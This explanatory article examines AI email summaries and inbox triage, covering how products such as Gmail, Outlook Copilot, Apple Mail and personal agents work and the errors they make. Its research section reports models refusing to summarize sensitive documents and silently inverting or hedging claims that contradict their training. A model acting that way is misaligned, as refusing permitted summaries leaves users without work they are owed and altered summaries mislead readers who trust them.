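# AI-generated email summaries and inbox triage: why users cannot reliably check them, and how far to trust them

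## What do AI email summaries and inbox triage do, and what would it take to verify them?

AI email assistants use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, mainly to summarize and triage a person's mail. Summarizing turns one or more emails (the source message) into a shorter text that the user can read instead. Inbox triage determines which messages the user should see, in what order, and which can wait or go unread. Spam filters and priority folders did simple forms of triage long before language models existed. Since late 2024, mail programs have begun to show summaries without the user asking for them. A newer kind of product, the personal agent, monitors a mailbox in the background and alerts its owner to whatever seems to need attention.

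Someone back from a week's leave can use an AI summary to catch up on a forty-message thread in half a minute. The assistant's work is hard to verify mostly because the obvious way to check it is to read the mail, which is what people use the assistant to avoid.

### How a thread becomes a summary

Google's help page *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* lists what Gmail's thread summaries provide, which is key points and replies, plus suggested reminders for tasks with a due date. It doesn't explain how Gmail prepares the thread. Any such feature needs roughly the same steps, though, and each one affects what the model has to work with. Suppose an office manager has exchanged a dozen emails with a caterer about a staff party.

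The software first groups messages into threads, using the subject line and the reference codes in each message's header. If the caterer starts a new email instead of replying, her message won't be in the thread or its summary.

Next, the software cleans the thread by deleting repeated text. Many mail programs copy the whole earlier conversation below each reply, so by the twelfth message the first one may appear twelve times. The software finds these copies by looking for the usual signs of quoted text, such as a line that starts with an angle bracket or a phrase like "On Tuesday Dana wrote". This works well unless someone answers a list of questions by typing between the quoted lines. Deleting those lines removes the questions and leaves only answers such as "yes" and "not before March".

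The thread may still be too long. A model accepts a limited amount of text at once, and every extra word costs the provider money, so a developer may cap the length and cut the excess, often the older messages. Capacity matters less than it did. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a February model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that accepts a million tokens (word fragments), far more than any ordinary thread contains. Cost still matters, especially for a free feature that summarizes long threads automatically.

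Attachments are separate files, so software has to open each one and extract its text before a model can use it. Some products skip this step. Gmail's triage feature, AI Inbox, does not support attachments, according to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*. If the caterer put her cancellation terms in a PDF, a tool that doesn't read attachments will miss them.

Finally, the model receives the remaining text with an instruction, perhaps to give the key points and open tasks in three sentences, and generates the summary. Many older summarizers were extractive, meaning that they copied whole sentences from the source. Language models usually produce abstractive summaries, which use new wording. These read better but can contain claims that nobody in the thread made. The length limit also forces the model to choose what to include, since a 60-word summary of twelve 150-word emails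 has one word for every thirty in the thread. The summary can also change after the user reads it. According to Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025), Gmail incorporates later replies into the synopsis, so Tuesday's card may differ from Monday's.

### How triage picks messages

Triage software gives each incoming message a score or category, using signals such as the sender, the user's past replies to that sender and the wording of the message. It then shows the user the messages above some threshold, or the few that rank highest. The rest form the discard pile, though most remain in the mailbox and can still be searched.

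Gmail triages mail in two stages. According to Google's *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time*, a machine-learning classifier first assigns each message to one of five tabs (Primary, Promotions, Social, Updates and Forums) using signals such as who sent it. Google says AI Inbox then draws only on the Primary tab, excluding spam, encrypted mail, delegated inboxes and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. From the remaining messages, it builds a list of suggested to-dos and a list of topics to catch up on. A school notice that the classifier files under Updates therefore never reaches AI Inbox.

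A triage system's recall is the share of important messages that it brings to the user's attention. Its precision is the share of the messages it surfaces that are important. Suppose 10 of the 200 messages that arrive in a week are important, and the system surfaces 12 messages, including 8 of those 10. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/12, or 67%. A lower threshold would usually catch more of the important mail but also let through more clutter. Where one filter feeds another, their recall figures multiply. If the tabs pass on 95% of the important mail and the next layer surfaces 90% of the important mail it receives, the user sees 85.5% of it (0.95 × 0.90).

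The user can estimate precision by reading just the 12 messages, but not recall, because the two missed messages are among the other 188.

### The products in December 2026

Gmail's summaries became a default in stages over less than eighteen months. Until 29 May 2025, phone users had to tap a button to get one. That day, Google began automatically placing summary cards on longer threads in English for paying customers. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* reports that summaries reached free personal accounts in the US in January 2026 and accounts worldwide by June. In the latest expansion, Google (2026) announced thread summaries for all adult users of Workspace, its suite for companies and schools. The rollout began on 10 November and could take up to fifteen days. These summaries are on by default, so users who don't want them have to opt out.

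Google says Gmail has no separate switch for the summaries, so users who do not want them must turn off "smart features", which also removes help with writing and proofreading. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, adds that this also turns off automatic sorting into tabs, and that smart features are on by default everywhere except the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. Administrators can set a different default for their staff, but individual users can override it.

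AI Inbox has a smaller audience. According to Android Authority's *I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (2026), Google released it to trusted testers in January 2026, then to subscribers to a plan that cost $250 a month at the time, and in May to subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus and AI Pro plans. In June it was still in beta, available in English to users in the US.

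In Outlook, Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, provides the equivalent functions. In April 2026, Shrivastava reported in *Copilot can now draft emails in Outlook, manage calendar with your prompts* that members of Microsoft's early-access Frontier program could use Copilot to prioritize mail, pick out messages that need a response and summarize what they had missed while away. Microsoft is withdrawing an earlier triage feature, Prioritize My Inbox, between 26 October 2026 and the end of March 2027, according to Windows Central's *Outlook is about to lose this Copilot-powered inbox feature*. *Microsoft Today* (Touil, 2026) describes a November preview of Today, a Copilot briefing that reads email, calendar and chats to identify priorities. A user who has spent months learning where one of these features goes wrong has to learn the next one's errors from scratch.

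Apple added summaries to its Mail app in October 2024 on devices that support Apple Intelligence. The summaries replace an email's opening words in the inbox list, and Mail can also group priority messages at the top. Readers may use the summary to decide whether to open the email.

Personal agents do more, since they work through mail, calendar and other accounts while the user is away. Three large companies launched one within seven weeks. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, according to Revell's *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it is free for most uses, is rolling out in the US, and lets users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots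 explained*. OpenAI presented its agents, named dots, on 29 September. On 2 December it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and said that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. Dots can connect to mail from Google, Microsoft or iCloud. Anthropic opened Claude Duet as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers on 21 October. Only people in the US can join its waitlist, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

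Each morning, Anthropic's Claude Duet sends a brief with the day's most important items, CBS News reports. OpenAI describes dots as flagging changes the user might have missed, without being asked. Meta introduced daily briefings in July for its older assistant, Meta AI, according to Digital Trends' *Meta's Muse agent is getting closer*, and presents Muse as an agent that makes suggestions unprompted. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* notes that Duet checks connected accounts only every few hours, to save on usage limits, and that Anthropic is still testing its judgment about when to message the user. Anthropic has also acknowledged that Duet can misjudge urgency (CNA, *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*), which can cause a user to miss a deadline.

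All three companies require the agent to ask the user before it takes certain kinds of action, such as sending an email. These approval gates don't cover leaving a message out of the morning brief, which doesn't count as such an action.

### Two different things to hand over

A user who relies on a summary of an email thread still knows the message exists. She can see the sender's name and subject line, and if something seems odd, she can scroll down to the full text. When she relies on triage, the system determines whether she learns of the message at all, so if it makes a mistake, she may see nothing that would prompt her to check.

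In a few weeks with AI Inbox, the Android Authority reviewer found it both useful and inconsistent. It surfaced a warning about unauthorized parking from his apartment complex, which he might well have ignored because the subject line was "A new post has been added to the wall". But when he and his partner received the same email, it sometimes highlighted it for only one of them. He could notice this only because they could compare inboxes, and most mail has no second recipient to compare with. He decided to treat the feature as a safety net and not to count on it for important dates, which seems right when its misses are this hard to notice.

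People already ask agents to do more than act as a backup check. The reporter in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* connected his personal Gmail account to Muse and gave it what he considered a simple task: "Just check that there's nothing pressing I've missed." If Muse replied that he had missed nothing pressing, that would be a claim about every message it did not show him.

Products often combine summarizing and triage. AI Inbox both selects messages and condenses them, so it can summarize the right message badly, or summarize accurately but leave out a more urgent message. Google says its "Mark all as read" button also marks the affected emails as read in the ordinary inbox. The user then can't tell from the unread marker which emails she opened and which she knows only from a line of summary.

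### Is it true, and is it all there?

Checking a summary means asking whether what it states is true of the source message and, separately, whether it includes everything that mattered. Suppose the caterer wrote, "We can hold the price at $4,200 until Friday, provided you send final numbers by noon on Wednesday."

The summary "The caterer will hold the price at $4,200 until Friday" contains a distortion, a statement that changes what the source says, in this case by dropping a condition. The summary is therefore not faithful, because a faithful summary contains only what the source message supports. "The caterer has quoted $4,200" is faithful, but the office manager still misses her Wednesday deadline because of an omission, which means the summary leaves out something in the source that the reader needed.

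The two checks take different amounts of work. To test faithfulness, a reader finds the passage behind each statement, so the work grows with the length of the summary. Source links, which lead from a statement to the passage it came from, can shorten the search. To test for omissions, she has no statement to trace and must read the whole thread, which is the work she was trying to avoid. What counts as an omission also depends on the reader. The Wednesday deadline matters to the office manager, while her colleague in accounts may need only the price.

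The same two questions apply to triage. Users can check precision, or whether the surfaced messages deserved attention, by reading those messages. To check recall, or whether all the important messages surfaced, someone has to look through the ones the tool left out.

### What "reliably" requires

To check an AI email assistant reliably, a user has to find out how often it makes mistakes, with less effort than reading the mail would take. Suppose a thread takes five minutes to read and its summary takes twenty seconds. If she checks every summary against its thread, each one takes five minutes and twenty seconds, so she would do better to ignore the summaries. If she checks one thread in ten, her average falls to fifty seconds per thread, but for the other nine she relies on an error rate estimated from the ones she checked.

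That rate has to describe her own mail, since an assistant that handles newsletters well may do badly with contracts. It also has to separate harmless errors from serious ones, because she could tolerate a clumsy paraphrase in one of every twenty summaries but not a missing deadline that often. Google's help page for thread summaries warns that Gemini features "may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information" but doesn't say how often, so a user can't tell whether to expect an error in one summary in ten or one in a thousand.

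Without a known error rate, people tend to rely on experience, which can mislead them when a tool mostly works. Automation complacency is the decline in monitoring that follows when an automated system usually performs well. Over-reliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong and checking would have shown the error. If the office manager reads "The caterer will hold the price at $4,200 until Friday", puts off the headcount until Thursday and loses the price, she has over-relied on the summary, because the thread below it contained the condition it left out. If triage had kept the caterer's email off her list altogether, the same loss would be over-reliance only in a weaker sense. Checking would still have shown the error, but she would have had to search the emails left off the list with no reason to suspect that one mattered.

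## What gets lost or changed between an email and its summary?

Suppose a theater has to send its printer the finished files for its next show's programs by 5 p.m. on Wednesday. On Monday morning Lena, who runs the theater's office, emails Joan at the printing firm to ask for more time. Joan replies that she can "probably" manage Thursday but has to check with the press room. An hour later she writes again: "We can take the files on Friday, but only if I have the attached change form, signed, by noon on Wednesday. Otherwise the old deadline stands." Lena's colleague Marcus then objects: "I'm not comfortable with this. The form makes us pay a rush fee if we're late again, so please don't sign it until Ruth in finance has read it." Owen, the designer, replies last: "Friday works for me. Lena, can you get Ruth to look at the form today?"

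After a day of meetings, Lena opens her inbox and sees this summary above an email thread: "Deadline extended to Friday; team agreed."

The summary leaves out Joan's condition that she will accept the files on Friday only if she gets a signed form, and otherwise still wants them on Wednesday. It also presents a disagreement as consensus, since Owen said only that Friday suited him and Marcus objected. And it omits Owen's request, the only thing in the thread that Lena has to do today. If she acts on the summary, Joan won't get the form, and the files will still be on Owen's computer when the Wednesday deadline passes.

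Even so, Joan did offer Friday, and a team member did say that Friday worked, so the summary isn't a fabrication. Someone who skimmed the thread might have come away with the same impression.

### The kinds of error

A summarizer could get the same five emails wrong in other ways. The table lists eight kinds of error, each with an invented example.

| Error | What the thread contains | What a faulty summary might read |
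|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Joan will take the files on Friday if she has the signed form by noon on Wednesday | "Printer will take the files on Friday" |
| Lost hedge or negation | Joan can "probably" manage Thursday; Marcus asks Lena not to sign yet | "Joan confirmed Thursday"; "Marcus asked Lena to sign the form" |
| Wrong speaker | Marcus objects to the rush fee | "Joan raised concerns about the rush fee" |
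| Superseded decision reported as current | Joan's offer of Friday replaces her talk of Thursday | "The printer can give us until Thursday" |
| Disagreement turned into consensus | Owen is happy with Friday; Marcus objects to the terms | "The team agreed" |
| Changed tone | Marcus is "not comfortable" and wants Lena to hold off | "Marcus had a question about the form" |
| Invented detail | Marcus mentions a rush fee but no amount | "The form carries a $200 rush fee" |
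| Omitted request | Owen asks Lena to have Ruth read the form today | Nothing about Ruth or the form |

Every error in the table except the omitted request is a distortion, but many distortions begin as omissions. If a summarizer cuts "but only if" and the words after it from Joan's sentence, the remainder is false. If it leaves out Marcus's email, "the team agreed" becomes a fair reading of the remaining emails. But it can leave out Owen's request without making any other statement in the summary false.

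Some of these errors would also be easier for Lena to catch than others. She could search the thread for "$200" and find nothing, but to see that "the team agreed" is wrong, she would have to read what each member wrote.

### Why summaries go wrong

Conditions, hedges and speakers' names are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. A tight word limit makes these cuts more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, since thirty words would have given Lena nearly everything she needed: "Printer takes files Friday only if it gets the signed form by Wednesday noon. Marcus objects to a fee clause. Owen asks you to have Ruth read the form today."

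Research on other kinds of text also suggests that length is only part of the problem, and that the models' weakness lies partly in choosing what to keep. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It used five collections of documents, none of them email, ranging from very long texts to material in 24 languages. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, but annotators still rated them as more informative.

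Liu and colleagues also found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers, who reorganize the material. This could matter for email, where the last message in a thread may cancel the first. If Joan writes "Thursday" and later "Friday", the summary has to show that Friday replaces Thursday and isn't a second option. A summary that goes through the messages in order is more likely to include the outdated plan. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test superseded decisions.

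Summaries of conversations can also confuse who promised what to whom. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a collection of chat dialogues. Pam has no time to pick up balloons for a birthday party, so Robert offers to do it and asks her to text him the store's address. In a model's summary, Robert "agreed to help by providing the address of the store". The summary has the right people and the right address, but it gives Robert the task he had asked Pam to do. If this had been an email, Pam might have waited for Robert to send an address that he was expecting from her.

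Email also carries meaning in its layout, which a model may not receive intact. *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025), a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, collects errors that its author spotted within a few days in Apple's summaries of his own email. One summary of a shipping notice listed his $4.27 order for a used book as $427. The email apparently set the cents apart by their style, and the software probably lost that distinction when it reduced the page to plain text. Another summary added up three numbers from a receipt for e-bike rides, although he had taken only two rides. These are among the few published errors that come from real email, but they are one man's anecdotes and don't show how common such mistakes are.

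### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

A model may also misreport a clear message because the message contradicts what the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 940 pairs of documents. Each document was a formal report, averaging 264 words, that presented one claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in that claim, which agreed with what models normally treat as true in one document and contradicted it in the other. Twenty-two model versions summarized both documents, and another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary that reported the claim accurately but added a clearly separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.

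For each model, the researchers calculated what they call the FaithGap:

FaithGap = (% of summaries that are faithful when the claim agrees with the model's training) − (% that are faithful when it does not)

A model that reports both kinds of claim equally well has a gap of zero. When simply told to summarize, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, summarizing about 99% of the agreeable documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the contradictory ones. The documents in each pair had the same structure and wording apart from the claim, so the difficulty of the text can't explain the difference.

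Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", which makes the sender appear less certain than she was. Others inserted a word such as "falsely" or "debunked", followed the claim with a correction, or recast the whole document as satire. Some models refused to write a summary. Other summaries stated the opposite of the source with no sign of the change. Zahraei and colleagues consider this silent inversion the most dangerous alteration.

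Two models with similar failure rates can pose quite different risks, because a reader can see when a model refuses to summarize a document but not when its summary inverts the document's claim. On documents about sensitive subjects, such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and inverted the claim 1.3% of the time. Tulu 3 70B, an openly available model, inverted it 46.9% of the time. An earlier version of Tulu 3 70B did so in 6.2% of cases, before its developers applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the one marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of false claims tend to be marked as the worse answer, so the model learns to avoid them.

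The researchers wrote prompts to reduce the problem, but these did not solve it. The larger models did worse when they reasoned in writing before summarizing. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Most office email should escape this problem, because models have no prior belief about matters such as whether Joan will take the files on Friday. When Zahraei and colleagues used documents on subjective questions, where models also lack firm prior beliefs, the gap fell close to zero, and under the plain instruction every model summarized at least 86.6% of them faithfully. The risk is greater when a sender is mistaken about something the model has learned. A relative might write that she has stopped taking her tablets because of something she read, or a supplier might insist on a total that doesn't add up. In both cases the recipient needs to know what the sender wrote, including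 the mistake. If the summary gave the correct total instead, the recipient wouldn't know that she and the supplier disagreed about the bill. The study used formal reports, not personal messages, so how often this happens in real email is unknown.

### Apple's notification summaries

Errors like these reached the public in Apple's notification summaries. The feature arrived with iOS 18.1 in October 2024, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. It condenses several alerts from an app into one short text on the lock screen, and it covers texts and emails as well as news. The errors that made headlines came from news alerts, where anyone could compare the summary with the published story.

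TechSpot reported that Apple's AI summary feature produced a false BBC headline on 13 December 2024, 48 hours after its UK launch. The notification carried the BBC's logo and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. Newser's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Botched AI Headline* gives the full notification, which combined three BBC stories. The other two items, about a Syrian mother and a police raid in South Korea, were correct, so a reader who checked only one of those would have had no reason to doubt the rest.

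The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, and Apple declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. A similar error involving The New York Times had already come to light. *14th December 2024* (Willison, 2024) relates that Ken Schwencke had caught the feature shortening a headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". A warrant can lead to an arrest, just as Joan's offer could lead to a later deadline, but both summaries report the outcome as if it had already happened, an error that dropping a single word from a headline can cause.

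More errors followed. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists a notification, sent before the world darts final, that Luke Littler had won it, and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Vibe 107.6's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* reports that other outlets were affected, including Sky News and The Daily Telegraph, and that one summary suggested the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had changed his mind on inheritance tax.

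In early January 2025, the BBC demanded an urgent fix from Apple. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) noted that users could report bad summaries to Apple, but that Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received. Outsiders therefore had a few striking screenshots but no error rate. Apple at first promised clearer labels and left the feature running, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*.

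Within weeks Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. In the test version of iOS 18.3, it also put the remaining summaries in italics, marked the feature as a beta, warned that it could make mistakes, and let users switch it off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. An Apple spokesperson told the BBC that the company was working on improvements, as *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports.

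Email summaries carried on. The $427 book dates from March 2025, two months after the suspension.

News summaries returned that July in the fourth test version of iOS 26. Users now had to opt in, and those who did saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users could also report concerns about a summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer* reports that a caption identified the notifications as summaries. The feature stayed in the finished version of iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*.

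The setup screen offered three categories of apps: news and entertainment, communication and social, and everything else. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that only the news category had a warning. Nothing suggests that a model that garbles headlines will summarize a landlord's message more accurately. The more likely reason only news had a warning is that publishers complained. The BBC could see a false statement next to its logo, but Joan will never see the summary Lena's phone makes of her email, so she can't complain that it dropped her condition.

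Later tests found that Apple's model also tends to fill in what a message leaves unclear. The non-profit AI Forensics reached the model through the interface that Apple offers to app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The group's *On-Device Foundational Biases* reports on 900 messages that didn't make clear which person a description applied to. The model invented a connection in 15% of cases, and 72% of those inventions followed a social stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model one third the size, invented one in only 6% of cases. In a separate test with ambiguous pronouns, 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to a person in a particular profession.

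AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* cautions that the researchers deliberately made these messages ambiguous, so the percentages don't apply to everyday mail. But people do write ambiguous emails. If a colleague writes "Ruth told Lena that she needs to sign it", a summary that names Ruth as the signer may send the job to the wrong person, whereas the original sentence would have prompted someone to ask.

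### How often summaries contain unsupported statements

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by counting hallucinations, meaning statements that the source doesn't support. One often-cited ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara has each model summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sports and business. It tells the model to use only the article and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

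Vectara introduced this version of the test in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, reached 13.6%. All of these companies have released newer models since, so the figures show the rough scale of the problem but don't describe today's products.

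Hallucination rates could be higher or lower for email than for articles. Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer and more complex articles, and since most emails are short and simple, they might produce fewer. But threads might produce more, because they have several people who interrupt, correct and contradict one another, while an article usually has one author and one account of events.

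Chats are closer to email in this respect. Huang and colleagues had four small models summarize news stories and chat dialogues, and used GPT-4o to mark passages that the source didn't support. It found such passages in 83% of the chat summaries by Llama 3.2 1B and 30% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, a model about eight times as large. On one collection of news stories, the rates were 64% and 17%. The other two models did not consistently fail more often on chats. But for all four models, a larger share of the text was unsupported in faulty chat summaries than in faulty news summaries.

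These models are weak by 2026 standards, and a large model in a data center should do far better. They are still relevant to phones, because Apple's on-device model is between the two Llama models in size, with about three billion parameters according to Apple's technical report, as cited by The Decoder. Size isn't the only thing that matters, and Apple trained its model differently, so these figures don't give an error rate for Apple Mail. They do show that the best models' results are a poor guide to the accuracy of a small model's summaries.

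### Will newer models fix this?

Much of this evidence may soon be out of date. The leading models had similar scores near the top of Vectara's earlier ranking, which is one reason the company built a harder test. The drop from 83% to 30% between a very small model and a somewhat larger one is also large.

Better training also helps, as Huang and colleagues found when they retrained the small models using the errors they had marked. Their most effective method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability that a model will produce the words marked as unsupported. After this training, the summary of Pam and Robert's chat correctly reported that Robert had asked for the address. All three methods they tried improved faithfulness overall, but a summary produced with one of the other two wrongly reported that Pam had asked for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, which she had planned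 to do herself.

Newer and more capable models aren't always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro had about four times the hallucination rate of the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, the FaithGap grew with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. A larger model is better at following a complicated thread, but it also has firmer prior knowledge, which can override what is in the thread. A provider that switches to a stronger model may therefore reduce some errors and increase others.

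The bigger problem with this defense is that hallucination rates don't measure omissions. From the five emails in her thread, Lena needs to learn five things:

- Joan has offered to take the files on Friday.
- The offer depends on a signed form reaching her by noon on Wednesday.
- Without the form, Wednesday's deadline stands.
- Marcus objects to the form.
- Owen has asked Lena to have Ruth read it today.

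Now suppose the summary reads "The printer has offered to take the files on Friday if the theater returns a form." Nothing in it is false, so a perfect detector would find no hallucinations in it. But Lena learns only the first item and half of the second. She doesn't find out when the form is due, that a colleague objects to it, or that Owen has given her a task.

Leaving things out can even improve a model's score. Suppose each statement in a summary independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported. A summary with five statements then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 2% for a summary with one statement. A developer could cut the measured error rate by almost four fifths just by shortening summaries from five statements to one. Vectara partly guards against this by publishing the average length of each model's summaries. It also reports how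 often each model refuses to summarize, so that a model can't rise in the ranking by skipping difficult articles. But average length doesn't show whether the summaries left out anything important.

To measure omissions, someone who knows what the reader needs has to decide what a summary should contain, as in the list above, before looking at it. This is harder to automate than checking statements against a source. Researchers also have few private threads they can use for this work.

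Liu and colleagues' informativeness ratings come closer to measuring what a summary leaves out than a hallucination count does. Three annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also ranked all six summaries of each source. The human summary ranked above any given model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries also scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. The five models also preferred the human summaries when they acted as judges, with each barred from scoring its own work.

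A model might have seen the published human summaries in its training data, so the researchers had people write new ones, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew. The lead persisted when the researchers gave the models more specific instructions or asked them to correct their own drafts.

These results are limited as evidence about email. We can't tell from a half-point lead on a five-point scale how many deadlines or requests the models left out. The annotators rated informativeness for a general reader, not for someone who has to act on the message, such as by signing a form. Lena also has no human assistant to summarize her threads, so a model that falls short of a careful writer may still be useful to her. The study does establish that strong models from 2026 still had room to improve on content, even in documents that didn't have a condition buried in the third message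 of a thread.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence, but their summaries contained less of the important information.

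## Can a reader spot a bad summary?

When Lena read "Deadline extended to Friday; team agreed", nothing in those six words suggested a problem. One might argue that she couldn't have spotted the error, however carefully she read, because:

- A summary carries no trace of what it left out.
- Fluent wording doesn't show that a summary is accurate.
- So a reader who has only the summary can't judge it.

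Suppose there were a second thread in which Joan offers Friday with no conditions and everyone is happy. A model could summarize that thread in the same six words. Any test Lena applies to the words alone will give the same result for both threads, and that result will be wrong for one of them. To tell whether the summary is accurate, she needs information from outside it, either from the thread itself or from what she already knows.

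### Traces of a missing fact

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a reader can look up an invented claim but not a missing fact, because it leaves no words to look up. When only part of a fact is missing, though, the rest can act as a clue. If Lena reads "The printer will take the files on Friday if the theater returns a form", she may well ask which form it is and when it is due. If the model also cuts the form, she has nothing to ask about, so the summary that omits more raises fewer questions.

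A reader also can't infer that nothing is missing because the statements in a summary are accurate. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check summaries by eight models for factual errors in each sentence and for coverage of a list of key facts from the source. On English documents, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 87% for faithfulness and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86%, but Gemma's summaries covered only 37% of the key facts, compared with 50% for GPT-4o's. A reader who verified every sentence would have rated the two models about equally. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may cover more, but a reader still couldn't tell how much more by checking the sentences.

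### Smooth wording

A garbled summary is a useful warning, but a well-written one offers little reassurance, as Liu and colleagues' coherence scores showed.

Karkehabadi and colleagues' study of omissions provides another test. They took 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a particular fact and the other left it out. As a baseline, they measured the probability that four language models assigned to each summary, given the transcript. If incomplete summaries read less naturally, the models should have assigned them lower probabilities. Given one incomplete and one complete summary at random, this score identified the incomplete one 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. What seems natural to a model may differ from what seems natural to a person. Still, the models had the transcript, while Lena has only the summary.

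### What the reader already knows

The best reason to doubt that readers can't reliably spot a bad summary is that they usually know something about their own mail. If Lena has worked with Joan for years and Joan has never moved a deadline without paperwork, the summary "Deadline extended to Friday" may look too simple to her. The blogger who found his $4.27 book listed at $427 presumably knew he hadn't paid hundreds of dollars for it. His collection is evidence that readers catch some errors without help, but it could include only the errors he noticed, so it can't show what share he caught.

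Background knowledge is most useful on a familiar project, for catching errors that conflict with settled facts, such as a wrong price or an objection attributed to someone who would never make it. It helps much less with an email from a new sender, because Lena has no expectations that the summary could contradict. It also does little to reveal a missing request. Lena didn't expect Owen to ask her for anything, so a summary that omits his request looks normal to her.

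A reader's knowledge can mislead her if a decision has changed since she learned of it. Suppose Joan told Lena by phone that Thursday would work, then emailed to offer Friday instead. Lena would expect Thursday, so a summary that wrongly gave Thursday would look right to her, and a correct one would look like a mistake.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much it can help to notice that a summary looks odd. Suppose 10 of every 100 summaries are bad, and Lena's knowledge makes 4 of those 10 look odd, along with 5 of the 90 good ones. A summary that looks odd then has a 44% chance of being bad (4 of 9), so she should open the thread. For one that looks normal, the chance falls only from 10% to 6.6% (6 of 91), and 6 of the 10 bad summaries are in this group. With a new sender, she might notice none of the 10, and then she could infer almost nothing from a summary looking normal.

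### Why readers don't allow for what is missing

Psychologists have found that when people can't see what a summary left out, they tend to forget that it must have left out a lot, so they don't trust it any less. In consumer research this is called omission neglect. People judge a product by the features in its description and give too little weight to features the description doesn't mention.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) reports an experiment in which participants saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start, such as battery or fuel system faults, with a last branch for "all other problems". They estimated what share of failures each branch would account for. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". A second group saw it without three of the named branches, including the ignition system, so those causes now belonged under "all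 other problems". Going by the first group's estimates, the second group should have put about 47% there, but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing causes.

The diagram had a branch that reminded people of other causes, but an email summary has no line for "everything else in the thread", so its reader gets even less prompting. The experiment suggests why "team agreed" can feel like a full account of five emails. But estimating causes of car trouble is a different task from reading mail, so the effect may not be the same size.

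### Checking with the source in view

If Lena opens the thread, she can read the condition herself, so the argument about readers who see only the summary no longer applies. But studies suggest that people miss many errors even when they can compare a summary with the original text.

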